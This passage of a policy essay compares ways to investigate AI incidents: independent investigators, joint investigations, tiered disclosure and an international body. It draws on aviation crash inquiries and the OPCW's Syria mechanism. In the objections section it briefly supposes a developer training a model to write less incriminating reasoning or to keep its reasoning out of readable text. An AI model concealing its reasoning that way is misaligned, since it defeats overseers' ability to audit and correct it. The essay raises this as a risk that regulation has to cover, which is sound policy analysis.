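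Developers also need a reason to take part in joint investigations. Governments could make participation a condition of public contracts, or large customers could ask for it. Without such pressure, a developer could withdraw after the first embarrassing incident. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that a new caucus in the House of Representatives hopes to gather developers, independent experts and officials to respond to incidents. Those meetings could inform lawmakers, but they wouldn't give anyone the transcripts.

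### Raw records for a few people, findings for the public

Xiyue proposes tiered disclosure, which shares records according to who needs them. The public would get the status of the investigation, evaluators and officials would get a detailed account of what happened, and only people who need the details of a working exploit to fix the vulnerability would get them. Anyone who withheld information would have to identify a specific risk of releasing it and accept a later review.

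Anthropic and AISI used a simple form of tiered access for AISI's July incident, in which a few researchers read full transcripts and more read redacted copies. Aviation has used tiered access for decades. A small group from the parties to the investigation listens to the cockpit recording in the NTSB's laboratory and writes a transcript. The NTSB can't legally publish the audio, but it publishes the relevant parts of the transcript, usually with the other factual reports. This lets engineers learn what the pilots said without the crew's families having to hear the recording on the news.

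An AI transcript may include stolen passwords, instructions for attacks and the conversations of customers who did nothing wrong. Its chain of thought is also commercially valuable, because a rival could train its own model on it. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore have good reason to restrict access to thousands of raw transcripts, but less reason to withhold thirty short excerpts or a list of what the agents did each day.

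Sorting the records safely is harder than it looks. In May 2026, the NTSB suspended public access to its investigation files because people had used AI to rebuild cockpit audio from the UPS crash, according to the OECD's *AI Reconstructs and Leaks Protected Cockpit Audio from UPS Crash* (2026). They had worked from a spectrogram, an image showing the frequencies in a sound. Smits (2026) writes in *AI Has Found a New Way Into Aviation Crash Investigations* that the board had published the image inadvertently. That one image defeated the restriction on the recording, and the suspension closed other files to the public too. Someone investigating an AI incident could make the same mistake by, for example, publishing a summary detailed enough for a reader to reconstruct a working attack.

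Intelligence agencies could use tiers too. An agency might show its intercepts to a few cleared investigators, who would publish only their level of confidence and whether the intercepts supported the finding. Rep. Moran's office describes a similar approach in the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would protect classified and sensitive information and let agencies share reports with each other.

The value of tiered disclosure depends on who assigns the tiers. If the developer does, the result is close to what OpenAI gave METR. If an agency does, it can use classification to hide its own errors. An independent investigator could assign the tiers and let a judge review disputed decisions. Tiered disclosure would then supply the rules for what the investigator publishes, so the two aren't really alternatives.

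### An international body and the Syrian precedent

Some incidents cross borders, as the Australian breach did, and a government may not believe another country's explanation. An international body could collect evidence from both sides and publish a finding. The closest precedent is a body that investigated chemical attacks in Syria.

Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning those weapons, could establish whether someone had used chemical weapons in Syria but had no authority to say who. In August 2015, the UN Security Council voted unanimously to create the Joint Investigative Mechanism, a joint UN-OPCW body, to identify those responsible. The mechanism published its findings in reports to the Council. In a little over two years, it blamed the Syrian government for four attacks and the group Islamic State for two.

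Investigators relied partly on reference samples for their finding about the April 2017 attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun, where sarin nerve gas killed dozens of people. The OPCW had kept samples of Syria's sarin ingredients from the stockpile the government gave up in 2014, and chemical markers in sarin from the attack matched those ingredients. An international AI body could similarly compare an attacker's behaviour with that of known models, but only if it had been able to test those models beforehand.

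The mechanism could continue only if the Security Council renewed its mandate. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed a renewal on 24 October 2017, two days before the investigators blamed Syria for the Khan Shaykhun attack. In November, Russia vetoed two more proposals, one of which would have allowed only a 30-day extension, and the mandate lapsed.

Russia objected that the investigators hadn't visited Khan Shaykhun or taken samples at the airbase from which the attack allegedly came. The town was dangerous to visit, but these were real weaknesses, and ending the mechanism didn't fix them.

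Other countries eventually found a way round the veto. In June 2018, members of the OPCW, where no country has a veto, voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify attackers itself. Its new team published its first findings in April 2020, after a gap of almost two and a half years. The UN General Assembly, which also has no veto, had created a separate body in December 2016 to collect and preserve evidence for future trials, and Russia's vetoes didn't affect it.

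An AI body under the Security Council would be vulnerable in the same way, because the United States and China each have a veto and most frontier developers are based in one of those countries. Its founders could improve its chances by giving it a permanent mandate, decisions by majority vote and several sources of funding. It would still need an American law requiring OpenAI to cooperate before it could access the company's servers, and Congress could repeal that law.

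A less ambitious option is to copy the rule for aviation accidents. Under an international agreement, the country where an accident happens normally leads the investigation, and the countries that designed, built, registered or operated the aircraft may send representatives. If AI had the same rule, Australia would have led the inquiry into the Services Australia breach, with an American representative and advisers from OpenAI. No central body would hold the evidence. But the country leading the investigation may be at fault. Iran led the investigation after its forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020, and experts in Paris did not read the flight recorders until six months later.

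### How the arrangements compare

The table assumes that each arrangement works roughly as its supporters intend. For tiered disclosure, it assumes that an independent person assigns the tiers.

| | Independent investigator | Joint investigation | Tiered disclosure | International body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives raw records | The investigator; the parties' experts see what they need | The developer, victim and government, under a contract | A few cleared people | International staff, through national governments |
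| When | Within hours or days of a report | Within hours | After someone has sorted the records | Weeks or months later |
| Who may publish | The investigator alone until it finishes | All parties together, or each after a deadline | Cleared reviewers publish findings | The body, in reports to its members |
| Speed | Quick to preserve, slow to explain | Quickest in the first days | Moderate | Slow |
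| Independence | Strong from companies, weaker from the president | Weak if the developer can block the report | Moderate | Strong from companies, weak from powerful states |
| Private data and trade secrets | Good, with legal protection | Good | Good, unless a published file reveals a restricted one | Weakest, since more countries have access |
| Intelligence sources | Moderate; needs cleared staff | Good, since agencies keep their own records | Good | Poor |
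| Resistance to capture | Moderate | Weak | Moderate | Poor with a veto, better with majority votes |

The independent investigator does best on the set-up of the tests and the decisions of managers, where the Hugging Face inquiry was weakest. A joint investigation is better for the first few days, when stopping the agents matters more than a complete explanation. Countries could therefore agree on terms for joint investigations now, include tiered disclosure in them, and transfer serious cases to an independent investigator if a legislature creates one. An international body is the least practical of the four options as long as the countries with the most capable models can decline to take part.

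A state can capture a domestic investigator too. US law lets a president remove NTSB members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but in May 2025 President Trump dismissed Alvin Brown, the board's vice chairman. Fixed terms and a limit on how many members can come from one party, as in Markey's bill, make capture harder but don't prevent it.

### Objections

Developers may record less if they expect an investigator to collect everything. Airlines don't have that choice, because regulators require flight recorders and specify what the recorders must capture. An AI law could likewise require developers to keep transcripts of dangerous tests for, say, two years. Developers also have their own reason to keep transcripts, since they need them to find faults and train later models. They could more easily stop writing candid internal assessments than stop keeping transcripts. An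 investigator could partly make up for missing assessments by interviewing the people who would have written them.

A developer might comply with a record-keeping law and still train a model to write less incriminating reasoning, or keep the reasoning out of readable text altogether. The law would have to cover these changes as well as the deletion of files.

Engineers may also say less if lawyers can use their words in court. US law addresses this by barring anyone from using the NTSB's finding on cause as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, though the board's factual reports can still be used. Markey's rule against assigning fault has a similar aim, but it doesn't by itself keep a report out of court. With protection like the NTSB's, a victim suing OpenAI couldn't quote the investigator's opinion on cause but could use a reliable account of which agent did what.

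Even with this protection, the same records could support a prosecution, and California's attorney general would still want to know whether OpenAI had broken the law. Giving one agency priority, as Arnold and Llerena suggest, could delay him. Congress could let the safety investigator collect the evidence first, then require the investigator to pass on the original records but not what witnesses said in confidence. Some witnesses would still say little, because a good prosecutor can often work out from the records whom to question.

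One objection is that a central holder would gain the leverage that developers have now. An investigator with all the transcripts could shape the official explanation, favour a friendly company or delay a report until after an election. It would also be an obvious target for spies. In April 2018, Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers trying to hack the OPCW's wifi from a car park beside its headquarters.

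However, the investigator doesn't need to hold the only copy of the evidence. The developer and the victim could keep their original records, and an outside register could hold hashes of them. The law could also require the investigator to publish each party's dissent with its report and to reopen a case when new evidence appears, as parties to NTSB investigations can already request. If the investigator then misdescribed the Hugging Face transcripts, OpenAI or any outside expert who had read them could contradict it, and Hugging Face could do so from its own logs. Secret evidence, such as an intelligence agency's intercepts, would still be a problem because fewer people could contradict findings based on it.
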